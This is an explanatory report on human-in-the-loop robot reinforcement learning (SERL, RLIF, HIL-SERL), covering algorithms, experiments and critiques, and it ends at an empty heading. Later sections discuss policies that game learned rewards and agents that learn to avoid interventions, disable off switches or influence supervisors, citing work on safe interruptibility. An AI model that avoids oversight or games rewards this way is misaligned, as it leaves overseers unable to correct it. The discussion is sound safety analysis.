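# Human-in-the-loop robot reinforcement learning by Sergey Levine, Jianlan Luo and colleagues: SERL, RLIF and HIL-SERL

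## Trial-and-error learning on a real robot, and the SERL software

SERL, RLIF and HIL-SERL are systems for teaching robot arms manual skills by trial and error on physical hardware, with a person's help. All three use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, a program scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm changes the robot's behaviour to raise the score. They come from Sergey Levine's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jianlan Luo is first or joint first author of all three papers.

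The earliest of the three papers is *RLIF*, by Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), which appeared in November 2023 and uses a person's decision to take over from the robot as the training signal. *SERL*, by Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), followed in January 2024. In October 2024, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) added live human corrections to SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* and named the result HIL-SERL. This report describes SERL first because it is the simplest of the three.

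### Learning to insert a connector

Suppose a robot arm holds a connector and has to press it into a socket on a circuit board, with less than a millimetre to spare. Ten times a second, the software reads images from two cameras on the arm's wrist, along with the gripper's position, its speed and the forces on it. These readings make up the state. The policy is the learned rule that maps the state to the next action, here a small shift and rotation of the gripper. The reward is a number, and the policy is trained to maximise its total over time. The simplest choice is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the connector sits in the socket and 0 at every other moment. An attempt that misses by half a millimetre therefore gets the same reward as one where the gripper never leaves its starting position.

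With so little feedback, the learner needs a way to judge an action long before any reward arrives. It uses the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is a learned estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The estimate multiplies each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.97, a success ten steps away is worth 0.74 now and a success fifty steps away is worth 0.22, so maximising Q favours quick insertions as well as reliable ones.

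Each step produces a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The learner stores past transitions in a replay buffer and draws its training batches from there. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from transitions that the current policy did not produce, including those produced by a human. Before training begins, a person gives demonstrations by steering the arm through the whole task with a 3D mouse while the system records the transitions.

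The obvious way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning (BC) does this by supervised learning on the recorded pairs of state and action, training the policy to make the human's actions as probable as possible in the states where the human took them. It needs no reward. Its weakness is drift, in which a slightly wrong action takes the gripper somewhere that no demonstration passed through, and the policy's next action there is likely to be worse. Luo, Dong and colleagues note that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the person never fumbled an insertion, the recordings also don't show how to recover from a fumble.

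### Why physical hardware makes this hard

Reinforcement learning should correct the drift, because the policy practises in the states its own errors lead to. This practice takes little time or effort in a simulator, but every attempt on a real arm takes seconds. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from Levine's group, lists the main conveniences of simulation that are missing on a real robot: exact knowledge of where every object is, a ready-made reward, and an automatic reset to the starting state after each attempt.

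They tested the effect of removing these in a simulated task, in which a three-fingered hand moves an object to a target position. Given the object's coordinates and automatic resets, a standard algorithm reached the required accuracy after about 200,000 steps in its fastest configuration. With camera images instead of coordinates, and without resets, it never reached that accuracy. At ten actions a second, 200,000 steps would take more than five hours of continuous motion. SERL's fastest experiment took 20 minutes, enough for at most 12,000 steps at that rate.

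The robot can also break things. At the start of training, the policy's actions are close to random, and a random shove from a stiff arm can ruin a circuit board or the gripper.

### RLPD: getting more out of each attempt

SERL's answer to slow data is RLPD, short for Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, built it from soft actor-critic, an established off-policy algorithm, with a small number of changes. Levine is a co-author of that paper too. The algorithm trains two kinds of neural network side by side, one for the Q-function (with weights φ) and one for the policy π (with weights θ). In the notation of Luo, Xu and colleagues, whose HIL-SERL uses the same algorithm, the Q-function minimises

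$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s,a)-(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')])\big)^2\Big]$$

For a stored transition from s to s', the value of the action should equal the reward r plus the discounted value of the action the current policy would take at s'. The loss is the squared difference between the two. The barred φ marks a separate copy of the network that changes slowly, which keeps the target steady. Training on many batches passes value backwards through the task. The last push before the connector seats gains a high value first, then the alignment before the push, then the approach.

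The policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_\phi(s,a)]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,s))\Big]$$

This moves the policy towards actions with high Q-values. The entropy term H measures how random the policy's choices are, and its weight α keeps them varied so that exploration does not stop too soon. The demonstrations are used only as data, and neither loss penalises the policy for departing from the human's actions.

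RLPD draws half of every batch from the prior data and half from the robot's own experience. In SERL, the prior data are 20 demonstrations, so every batch contains steps from successful attempts even if the robot has not yet succeeded itself.

A second feature, layer normalisation, prevents runaway Q-value estimates. The target in the first loss includes the Q-value of an action chosen by the policy, which may be unlike anything in the data. If the network overestimates this value, the policy shifts towards the action, the inflated value feeds into the next target, and the estimates can grow without limit. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size, so the Q-value cannot exceed the size of the last layer's weights (up to a constant factor), however unusual the action. Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on simulated hand-manipulation tasks with sparse rewards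 and only 22 expert demonstrations, close to SERL's 20. It outperformed earlier methods, but made no progress on any of the tasks without layer normalisation.

RLPD also makes many updates for each step the robot takes, using more computation to reduce the time needed on the robot. Training this often on so little data can cause overfitting, so Ball and colleagues train a group of Q-networks, ten by default, and compute each target from one or two of them chosen at random. When the inputs are images, they also shift them slightly at random.

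In SERL, one process runs the robot and sends its data to another, which trains the policy on a graphics card and sends back updates. The part of the policy network that processes images starts with weights pretrained for ordinary image recognition, so it doesn't have to learn this from scratch in the robot's few minutes of experience.

### Rewards that the policy can fool

The learner still needs a signal that an attempt has succeeded. When a simple measurement cannot provide one, SERL uses a reward classifier, a network trained on labelled camera images to distinguish completed tasks from uncompleted ones.

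A classifier that stays fixed during training can miss failures that nobody thought to photograph, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards anything that scores well. If a cable dangling in front of its clip looks to the classifier like a cable inside it, the policy may learn to dangle cables.

To counter false successes, SERL includes VICE, a method from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018). A person supplies images of the finished task as positive examples. After each round of practice, the algorithm adds the states the policy just visited to the negative examples and retrains the classifier. A false success therefore loses its high score soon after the policy starts to produce it. Real successes are also added to the negatives, but they look the same as the positives, so retraining cannot drive their score to zero.

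Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. VICE finished nearer the goal on all three, and the fixed classifier failed outright on two: a four-legged robot crawling to a point and an arm pushing a cylinder. The fixed classifier was a rather weak baseline because its negative examples came from a policy that moved at random. It would have a better chance if a person deliberately collected near-misses for it.

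Training with a learned reward can still reinforce the wrong behaviour. In *CriticHack*, Jiaxuan Luo of Johns Hopkins University, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores images of robots at work. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawer, success rose and the rate of wrong-drawer openings hardly changed. On a physical Franka arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the policy they started from.

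Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores higher than the many attempts in which little happens, and training leads the robot to open the wrong drawer in some of those cases instead. The percentages are for Robometer and may not hold for a classifier built for a single task. But any learned reward that rates one kind of failure well above the rest can have this effect, even while the success rate rises.

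### Resetting the task

Resets are easy for circuit-board insertion and cable routing because the arm just moves to a new random position within a fixed region. They are harder with a loose object, which stays wherever the robot dropped it. SERL therefore trains a forward policy to carry the object from the right-hand bin to the left-hand one and a backward policy to carry it back, so that each policy's attempt sets up the other's next attempt.

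Zhu and colleagues found that policies trained with a learned reset controller, which always aims for one initial state, depended on a narrow range of starting points. They replaced the controller with a second policy that deliberately disturbed the scene. SERL's relocation experiment started the gripper above the centre of a bin each time, so it gives little evidence about other starting points. The SERL team counted both rewards and reset-free learning among the field's open problems.

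### Limiting the force of contact

SERL guards against damage in the low-level controller, which runs much faster than the policy. Ten times a second the policy sets a target pose for the gripper. An impedance controller then pulls the arm towards the target 1,000 times a second, much as a spring and a damper would:

$$F=k_p\,e+k_d\,\dot e+F_{ff}+F_{cor}$$

Here e is the gap between the measured pose and the target, ė is the rate at which the gap changes, and k_p and k_d set the stiffness and the damping. The remaining terms are a feed-forward force and a correction for the Coriolis forces from the arm's motion. If the policy puts the target two centimetres below the surface of the board, the arm cannot reach it, so the gap stays wide and the spring presses hard. A softer spring would press less but position the connector less accurately.

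SERL leaves the spring stiff and limits the gap. At each of the 1,000 steps the controller clips the target so that it lies no further than Δ from the arm's present pose. Between two steps the gap can then change by no more than 2Δ, and the spring and damper together cannot exert more than

$$k_p\,\Delta+2\,k_d\,\Delta f$$

where f is the control frequency.

Clipping the policy's actions would also limit the force, but it would severely hamper learning. Delicate parts call for a Δ on the order of micrometres. If each action were clipped to 100 micrometres, a policy taking ten steps per second would need 50 seconds, or 500 steps, to cover five centimetres and reach any reward. With the limit in the fast loop, the arm can follow 100 such small targets within one policy step. The gripper can therefore still travel a centimetre per policy step in free air, and the limit takes effect only when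 something blocks the arm.

The team advised against relying on a force sensor, because these sensors are noisy and hard to calibrate, and even with a good force threshold, someone would still have to design motions that stay below it.

SERL also expresses the gripper's pose relative to its pose at the start of the attempt, and the policy's actions relative to the gripper's current pose. Since the starting pose varies at random, this has the same effect as moving the socket during training. The trained policy can then cope when someone shifts the board, even during an attempt.

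### The experiments

Luo, Hu and colleagues tested the system on a Franka Panda arm on three tasks, giving it 20 demonstrations for each. They compared it with BC policies trained on 100 demonstrations each, roughly as much data as SERL's replay buffer held by the end of training. They ran 100 trials of each method on each task.

| Task | Source of reward | Training time | SERL successes | SERL's success rate compared with BC |
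|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-board insertion | Hand-specified, from position | 20 minutes | 100 of 100 | 10 times as high |
| Cable routing | Classifier | 31 minutes | 100 of 100 | 5 times as high |
| Object relocation | Classifier | 105 minutes for two policies | 100 of 100 | 1.7 times as high |

The ratios imply that BC succeeded in about 10, 20 and 59 trials out of 100. BC had five times as many demonstrations as SERL, but they did not make up for its lack of practice, and the gap was widest on the task that demands sub-millimetre precision. This fits the account of drift, since a centimetre of error usually does no harm when the target is a bin. SERL's policies were also at least twice as fast as the BC policies, and up to three times as fast as the human demonstrations they started from. BC has no similar way to gain speed, because nothing in it rewards finishing early.

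The team specified the board task's reward by hand, based on the part's position, so the 20-minute figure does not include learning from a classifier that might be wrong. Cable routing better shows how fast the whole system learns when the reward also comes from images.

Earlier systems for similar insertion tasks had generally needed longer or failed more often. DDPGfD, from 2018, reached 97% success on one task and 77% on another after 1.5 to 2.5 hours, with 30 demonstrations. SHIELD, which Luo and others published in 2021, reached 99.8% in 1.5 hours. InsertionNet, also from 2021, reached between 78.5% and 100% in 40 minutes, using design choices specific to insertion. The comparison is rough because the parts and tolerances differed between systems. SERL introduced almost nothing new in its algorithms, and the team credited its results to careful implementation.

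Researchers at the University of Washington then used SERL to train their own robot to insert a 3D-printed peg. Setting up the hardware and software took less than three hours. With 20 demonstrations, the policy converged in 19 minutes and succeeded in 100 of 100 trials. The software evidently works outside the laboratory where it was developed, but this was not an independent replication, because SERL's co-authors include Washington researchers.

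A group in Beijing reported less favourable results for SERL in July 2026. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, gave SERL 20 demonstrations on each of six tasks and trained it on each for only as long as their own method, AutoSERL, needed to succeed in all 50 trials. After 8 minutes of training, SERL inserted a USB plug in 20 of 50 trials and a power plug in none. After 25 minutes, it hung up a correction tape in 6 of 50. It failed all 50 trials at hanging up a hanger (after 33 minutes), hanging up a spoon (35 minutes) and pulling a drawer open with a hook (45 minutes).

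Eight minutes is less than half the time SERL needed for insertion in its own experiments, so the first two results show mainly that SERL learned more slowly than AutoSERL. The three zeros are harder to attribute to short training, since SERL had more time on those tasks than it had needed to master cable routing, although they used a different robot, with a many-fingered hand. AutoSERL extends SERL with rules that pull the arm back towards a recorded demonstration whenever it strays or gets stuck during training.

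SERL has no equivalent of those rules, so if its policy settles into wobbling beside the hook, only random exploration can get it out. In June 2024, the *SERL* software page by Luo, Hu and colleagues began recommending that users also intervene during training, which they can do on a Franka arm by just touching the 3D mouse. The system behind the 2024 results used human demonstrations recorded before training but no live corrections.

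## RLIF: learning from the decision to intervene

A person watching a robot practise can often see that an attempt is going wrong before it fails. RLIF uses the person's decisions about when to take over as its only training signal, so it needs no reward classifier or other measure of success.

### Imitation with corrections

Interventions were already common in imitation learning, where they corrected the drift of behavioural cloning. The standard method, DAgger, runs the learned policy and has a human label each state the robot reached with the action they would have taken. It adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the policy to copy them, and repeats. The data then cover the policy's own mistakes, so the loss in performance grows linearly with the number of steps, rather than quadratically as in behavioural cloning.

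People find it hard to give good answers this way. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *HG-DAgger* that drivers rely on feeling the car respond. Under DAgger, the car either ignores their steering or follows it only at random moments, so they start to steer differently. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person takes over when the policy errs and keeps full control until they hand it back. The method adds only these corrections to the dataset. On a driving task that involved weaving between stationary cars, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger.

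Both methods still train the policy to copy the human's actions, without measuring how well those actions worked. If the person always scrapes the peg along the rim before it drops in, a perfectly trained policy will scrape it too. This matters for robot arms because few people can steer one smoothly with a 3D mouse. Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022) observed in *ReIL* that HG-DAgger also learns nothing from the action that made the correction necessary.

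### The intervention as a reward

Luo and colleagues start from the idea that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation.

RLIF therefore gives a reward of −1 to the transition just before the human takes over and 0 to every other transition, including the human's corrections. RLPD, the off-policy algorithm that SERL also uses, then runs unchanged on all the data. A short attempt at inserting a peg might look like this:

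| Step | In control | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Policy | Carries the peg towards the hole, slightly off-centre | 0 |
| 4 | Policy | Pushes the peg against the rim | −1 |
| 5–6 | Human | Lifts the peg and centres it | 0 |
| 7–8 | Policy | Lowers the peg into the hole | 0 |

Training first pulls the Q-value of the push in step 4 towards −1. With γ at 0.99, the value of step 3 then falls towards −0.99, as long as the policy would push against the rim again from there, and the value of step 1 falls towards −0.97. A better-centred approach leads to no intervention and keeps a value near 0, so the policy shifts towards it. The human's way of lifting the peg carries no penalty, but the reward doesn't specifically encourage the policy to copy it either. Step 8, which completes the task, gets a reward of 0, the same as a step spent hovering.

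Earlier methods also learned from the decision to intervene. Parnichkun and colleagues describe a system that learned in 30 minutes to keep a car in its lane by maximising the distance driven before the safety driver stepped in. Their own method, ReIL, combines a task reward with a penalty for interventions and ends the episode at each intervention. Without that cutoff, the policy might get credit for the high rewards that a skilled human earns after taking over, and could gain by provoking corrections. RLIF largely removes this incentive, because the human's steps earn no more than the policy's uneventful ones and the takeover reduces the reward by 1.

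### Simulated experts with poor skills and good judgement

To vary the human's skill, Luo and colleagues simulated the human. The simulated expert has a policy π_exp, which supplies the corrections, and a separate reference value function Q_ref, which decides when to intervene:

$$P(\text{intervention}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s))>Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

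The expert usually steps in when Q_ref rates their own action above the policy's by more than δ. With β at 0.95, they miss 5% of such cases and step in needlessly in 5% of the others. Q_ref can come from a much better policy than π_exp, just as a football coach can judge a pass they can no longer play.

The tasks were rotating a pen with a simulated hand, walking on two legs, and hopping on one. The pen scores are success rates, and the walking and hopping scores are on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score.

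| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 65 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

With the weakest experts, HG-DAgger ended below plain behavioural cloning on all three tasks, so copying their corrections made the policy worse. RLIF did far better than those experts. It beat DAgger and HG-DAgger with one exception, although Luo and colleagues state that it did so consistently across all tasks. The exception was the walker with the best expert, where HG-DAgger with random interventions scored 112.7 and RLIF 109.0. That difference is within the spread between runs, and copying such a good expert does little harm.

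The results depended heavily on the quality of the judgement. The main walker results used a Q_ref at the 110 level. With the weakest expert, the score fell from 103 to 67 when Q_ref came from data at the 60 level, and to 34 at the 10 level. The main result with this expert therefore assumes a person who can barely do the task but judges it almost perfectly.

In HG-DAgger, by contrast, the simulated expert intervened when its action differed from the policy's by more than a threshold, whether or not the expert's action was better. If Q_ref had also controlled these interventions, HG-DAgger would have copied the weak expert mostly in states where the expert's action was an improvement, and the gap might have been smaller.

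RLIF's starting data also helped it. The replay buffer began with 10 to 50 trajectories from expert datasets, with every reward set to zero, the highest RLIF can give, so the learner started with skilled behaviour marked as faultless. On the hopper, RLIF with the weakest expert scored 75 even when interventions were random and unrelated to the policy's mistakes. This is probably because the random penalties fell only on newly collected steps, making the behaviour in the starting data look better by comparison. The same setup scored only 19 on the walker, so starting data alone cannot explain the 103 there. Informative timing and skilled starting data probably both contributed, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

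### Two tasks on a real arm

In the real-robot experiments, Luo and colleagues gave RLIF five deliberately imperfect trajectories for each task instead of an expert dataset. A person watched a Franka arm practise in attempts of up to five seconds and took over by touching a 3D mouse. The first task was to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The second was to unfold a cloth by hooking it and pulling it open, which would be hard to program a reward for.

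After six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes including resets and pauses, the policy inserted the peg in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 trials. These results show that a policy can learn from when a real person intervenes. They don't test the claim about weak experts, because nobody varied the operator's skill.

### What the theory guarantees

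Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for RLIF. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, meaning the discounted task reward it can expect, and let V_ref and V_exp be the values of the reference policy and the expert. The learned policy, with value V, falls short of the best by at most

$$\text{RLIF:}\quad V^*-V\le\min\{V^*-V_{\text{ref}},\,V^*-V_{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

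$$\text{DAgger:}\quad V^*-V\le V^*-V_{\text{exp}}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ε is the rate at which the learned policy's action differs from the expert's. For RLIF, ε is the larger of that rate and the rate at which the learned policy's action differs from the reference policy's. If V* = 80, V_ref = 78, V_exp = 40, δ = 1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.2/0.01 = 20 for both methods. RLIF's shortfall is at most 2 + 20 = 22, and DAgger's is at most 40 + 20 = 60.

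The paper concludes from this that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but that does not follow. An upper bound only limits how bad a result can be. If RLIF fell short by 20 and DAgger by 10, both bounds would hold and DAgger would be the better method.

The proof also models the human differently from the simulations, where the human compares the policy's action with their own. In the appendix proof, the human usually intervenes if the policy's action falls more than δ short of the reference policy's action under Q_ref, or of the expert's action under the expert's own value function. The human in the proof can therefore intervene because a better action exists, even one they would never have chosen themselves.

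Because of this difference, the theorem is false for the model that the team simulated. Under that model, a policy that copies the expert exactly is never worse than the expert, so the human steps in only at the minimum rate of 1 − β, and the policy earns the highest possible reward even if the expert is poor. Suppose the expert in the example disagrees with the reference policy in a fifth of the states it visits, and each time picks an action whose Q_ref value is 1.9 lower. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, this adds up to a loss of 0.2 × 1.9 × 100 = 38, which is the difference between 78 and 40. A copy of this expert has ε = 0.2 and falls short of the best policy by 40, well over the limit of 22.

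Under the proof's version, the human would step in on those same actions, because 1.9 is more than δ. But the theorem also assumes that the expert's own policy avoids interventions, so it does not apply to this expert. It covers only experts whose actions are all within δ of the reference policy's. It therefore excludes people who make occasional large mistakes, and the case for learning from them has to rely on the experiments.

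### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

Since RLIF never rewards success, a policy can get a perfect score just by avoiding interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) showed this with a simulated lunar lander in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. Their supervisor intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground, and the policy trained with RLIF learned to avoid the ground.

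They also explain why. If the supervisor objects to every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all interventions. But when the supervisor objects only to a single disastrous action, a vast number of policies avoid interventions, and most of them are useless. RLIF's reward is the same for all of these policies, so the learning algorithm's entropy term, which is unrelated to the task, determines which one is learned. In their tests, RLIF performed well when interventions were highly informative and got worse as they became less so. Their alternative, RIFT, adds a penalty for departing from the starting policy, so that among the policies that avoid interventions it selects one similar to the starting policy. This helps only if the starting policy already contains some useful information about the task. The supervisor in these tests could only stop the robot, whereas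 the human in RLIF also supplies corrections. Corrections show the learner useful states, but it still gets no extra reward for reaching them.

RLIF assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the policy's action is bad, and hovering counts as a bad action. Luo and colleagues told their operator to step in whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly, which includes doing nothing.

However, a rule that judges one action at a time can miss this. In practice, the simulations used a relative threshold, under which the expert usually stepped in if the value of the policy's action was less than about 97% of the value of the expert's own action. In a task that gives a reward only on success, with γ at 0.99, standing still for one step lowers the value by 1%, so a policy could stand still forever without crossing the threshold. A real person would eventually step in, but only because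 people judge progress over many steps.

People are also inconsistent about when they step in. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions shifted by more than a third of a second between viewings. At RLIF's ten actions per second, that moves the −1 reward by more than three steps, possibly onto a harmless action. For the second operator, 13% of the interventions shifted by more than 3.3 seconds.

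Their method keeps the −1 but adds a reward of 10 for completing the task, which removes the incentive to hover. It also learns the whole range of returns an action might produce, where RLIF learns only the average, and during training it picks actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. Its success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's, but it needs someone or something to detect success, which RLIF was designed to avoid.

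### Interruptions that should not teach anything

AI safety researchers usually see a robot that learns to avoid human intervention as a problem. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to interrupt a learning agent without changing what it learns to do. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it indoors. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it learns to stay inside. A more capable agent might learn to disable the off switch.

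They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though it will never be interrupted again. Q-learning, a basic off-policy algorithm, has this property under certain conditions, because it updates each value using the best next action, whatever the human forced the agent to do. Sarsa, a related on-policy algorithm, uses the action that was taken next, so interruptions lower its value estimates and it learns to avoid being interrupted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

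RLIF also uses an off-policy algorithm, but it makes interventions part of the reward, so the protection no longer applies. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already specified the right reward and that interruptions come from outside the task. In RLIF, by contrast, the reward comes only from interventions, so they are the only information about what the human wants. HIL-SERL is closer to Orseau and Armstrong's aim because it has a task reward and does not penalize interventions.

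The conflict is mild for an arm on a bench. The arm can avoid interventions by doing the task well, by idling, or by making errors the operator cannot see, but it cannot interfere with the 3D mouse the operator uses to intervene. A system that could influence its supervisor in more ways would have the same incentive to avoid interventions and more means of doing so.

### Later models of when people step in

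Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to explain the decision to intervene instead of penalising it. In their model, a person in state s who would take action a_h intervenes with probability

$$P(\text{intervention}\mid a_h,s)=\Phi\big(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\big)$$

The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term π̂ stands for what the person expects the robot to do, since they have to decide before seeing the action, and c is the effort of taking over. A person intervenes sooner when the robot is heading for a glass jar than for a plastic one, because a mistake would be worse. The model also uses the steps where the person does nothing, which suggest that the robot was doing well enough. MILE trains the policy and the estimate of π̂ together, so the model predicts both when the person intervened and what they did.

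On four simulated tasks with about 15 episodes of data, MILE did better than RLIF on three and tied on one. Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest that RLIF had too few samples, which is plausible because RLIF's own simulations used five trajectories in each of 100 rounds. MILE also had an advantage because the simulated humans intervened according to its own model. With a real person and a real arm, MILE reached 80% success at fitting a block through a matching hole after four rounds of three trajectories each, but Korkmaz and Bıyık did not run RLIF on that task. In a study with ten participants, their model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network. However, the model uses only the current moment, so it cannot represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

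*Q-OIL* (2026) tested the same learning algorithms with several kinds of simulated human and found that the algorithms' ranking depended on which kind was used. HG-DAgger, for example, looked better when the simulated human reacted to suboptimal actions, much as the one in RLIF does. A simulated human that stepped in when progress stalled gave the same ranking as experiments with real people. Simulated comparisons between RLIF, MILE and HG-DAgger are therefore weak evidence of which would work best with a real person intervening.

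Other recent methods rely less on the human to decide when to intervene. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a Q-function to imitate the human's rule for intervening, so that the robot can ask for help and the person need not watch constantly. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a second learned agent to decide when to intervene and to supply the corrections, and keeps the human as a safety backstop. *Res-HIL* (2026) still relies on the human for both. It uses the timing of interventions to shape the reward, as in RLIF, and trains the policy directly on the human's actions, as in HG-DAgger.

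## HIL-SERL: corrections during training on precise tasks

HIL-SERL keeps SERL's demonstrations, reward classifier and learning algorithm, and adds a person who watches the robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong, as in RLIF. Luo and colleagues used it on harder tasks than SERL's, including several that need two arms.

### One training run

In one of these tasks, the arm pushes a memory card (RAM) into its slot on a computer motherboard. It starts with the card in its gripper and has to line it up with narrow openings at both ends of the slot, then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted.

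The operator first gathers training data for the reward classifier by steering the arm around the workspace and labeling the camera images. This typically yields 200 images of a finished insertion and 1,000 of anything else, and takes about five minutes. HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough*, a user guide for the software, recommends including near misses among the failures, such as a card halfway in or held right beside the slot.

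The classifier for this task was 97% accurate. Its errors must be much rarer on the images the robot usually sees, because with an independent 3% chance of a false success at each step, about 95% of 100-step attempts would contain at least one. The operator collects more examples wherever the classifier turns out to be wrong.

Next, the operator records 20 demonstrations with a 3D mouse, and training begins. Each attempt lasts at most 100 steps, or ten seconds. The starting position varies within a range of 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and the software confines the arm to a box around the motherboard.

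At first the arm moves almost at random. The HIL-SERL walkthrough suggests that the operator leave it alone for 20 to 30 steps, then steer the card close to the slot and hand back control so that the policy can practise the insertion. Once the policy sometimes succeeds with little or no help, the operator steps in only when the policy keeps making the same mistake.

After 1.5 hours of training, the policy inserted the card in all 100 test trials. The intervention rate, the share of time steps under human control, had fallen to zero by the end of training. The run produced 32,000 transitions, or about 53 minutes of motion at ten steps per second. Resets and pauses took up much of the remaining time.

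### Corrections as data

HIL-SERL differs from RLIF mainly in taking its reward from the classifier and using interventions only as data. In the earlier peg example, HIL-SERL would give a reward of 0 for the push against the rim, which RLIF penalises, and 1 for the step that completes the task. A policy that hovers forever therefore gets a total reward of 0, the lowest possible.

*ReF-HIL* (2026), a later method, criticises HIL-SERL for not using the information that a human who intervenes wants the robot to change what it is doing. In HIL-SERL, a mistake lowers the Q-value only through the delay or failure that follows.

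HIL-SERL stores its data in two replay buffers. Demonstrations go into the demo buffer, the policy's own transitions go into the RL buffer, and corrections go into both. The learner draws half of every batch from each buffer.

This gives the human's data extra weight. Twenty demonstrations of up to 100 steps contain about 2,000 transitions, while the RL buffer holds 32,000 at the end of the RAM run. If the demo buffer held only the demonstrations, the learner would then draw each demonstration transition about 16 times as often as each transition from training. Early in the run, after 500 steps of practice, it would instead draw each training transition about four times as often as each demonstration transition.

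Corrections enlarge the demo buffer and so reduce the factor of 16. If the human controlled a tenth of the 32,000 steps, the demo buffer would hold 5,200 transitions, and the learner would draw each demonstration transition about six times as often as one of the policy's own. It would draw each correction about seven times as often, because corrections are in both buffers.

The extra draws mainly improve the Q-function's estimates in the states the human visited. As in SERL, they do not make the policy copy the human.

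The Q-function also needs plenty of the robot's own experience. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which compared HIL-SERL with methods that copy corrections, reports that HIL-SERL needed a tightly bounded workspace to train efficiently. When the operator intervened only after the arm had drifted far from the target, the data was not informative enough for HIL-SERL. The copying methods used the boundary mainly for safety.

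### When help inflates the Q-values

Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success. Such interventions make the Q-function overestimate future reward, particularly early in training, and can make learning unstable.

They do not explain the mechanism, but the loss for the Q-function suggests one. Suppose the policy shoves the card against the wrong part of the board, and the human takes over for 50 steps and finishes the insertion. The training target for the shove's value depends on the value of the action the policy would take next, not the one the human took. An accurate Q-function would give that action a low value, because the policy would probably fail from there. But if the only data from such states are the human's successful steps, the network may assign similarly high values to actions the policy has never tried. These inflated values then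 raise the estimated value of the shove. If the human hands back control early, the policy can try those actions and fail, which corrects the estimates.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which credit for the eventual success spreads back to the poor actions that forced the human to step in. Its method, PACT, uses a model of task progress to find those actions, then compares the Q-values of the human's action and the policy's action at the moment of takeover. If the policy's action has the higher value, PACT subtracts a share of the difference from the targets of the poor actions. This recovers some of the information RLIF uses while keeping a reward for success.

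Operators have to balance this risk against the need for early rewards. The HIL-SERL walkthrough recommends helping the policy enough that at least a third of attempts earn a reward, even early in training, because value then spreads through the task faster. Operators can follow both this advice and the warning by giving short corrections and leaving much of each attempt to the policy.

### A separate Q-function for the gripper

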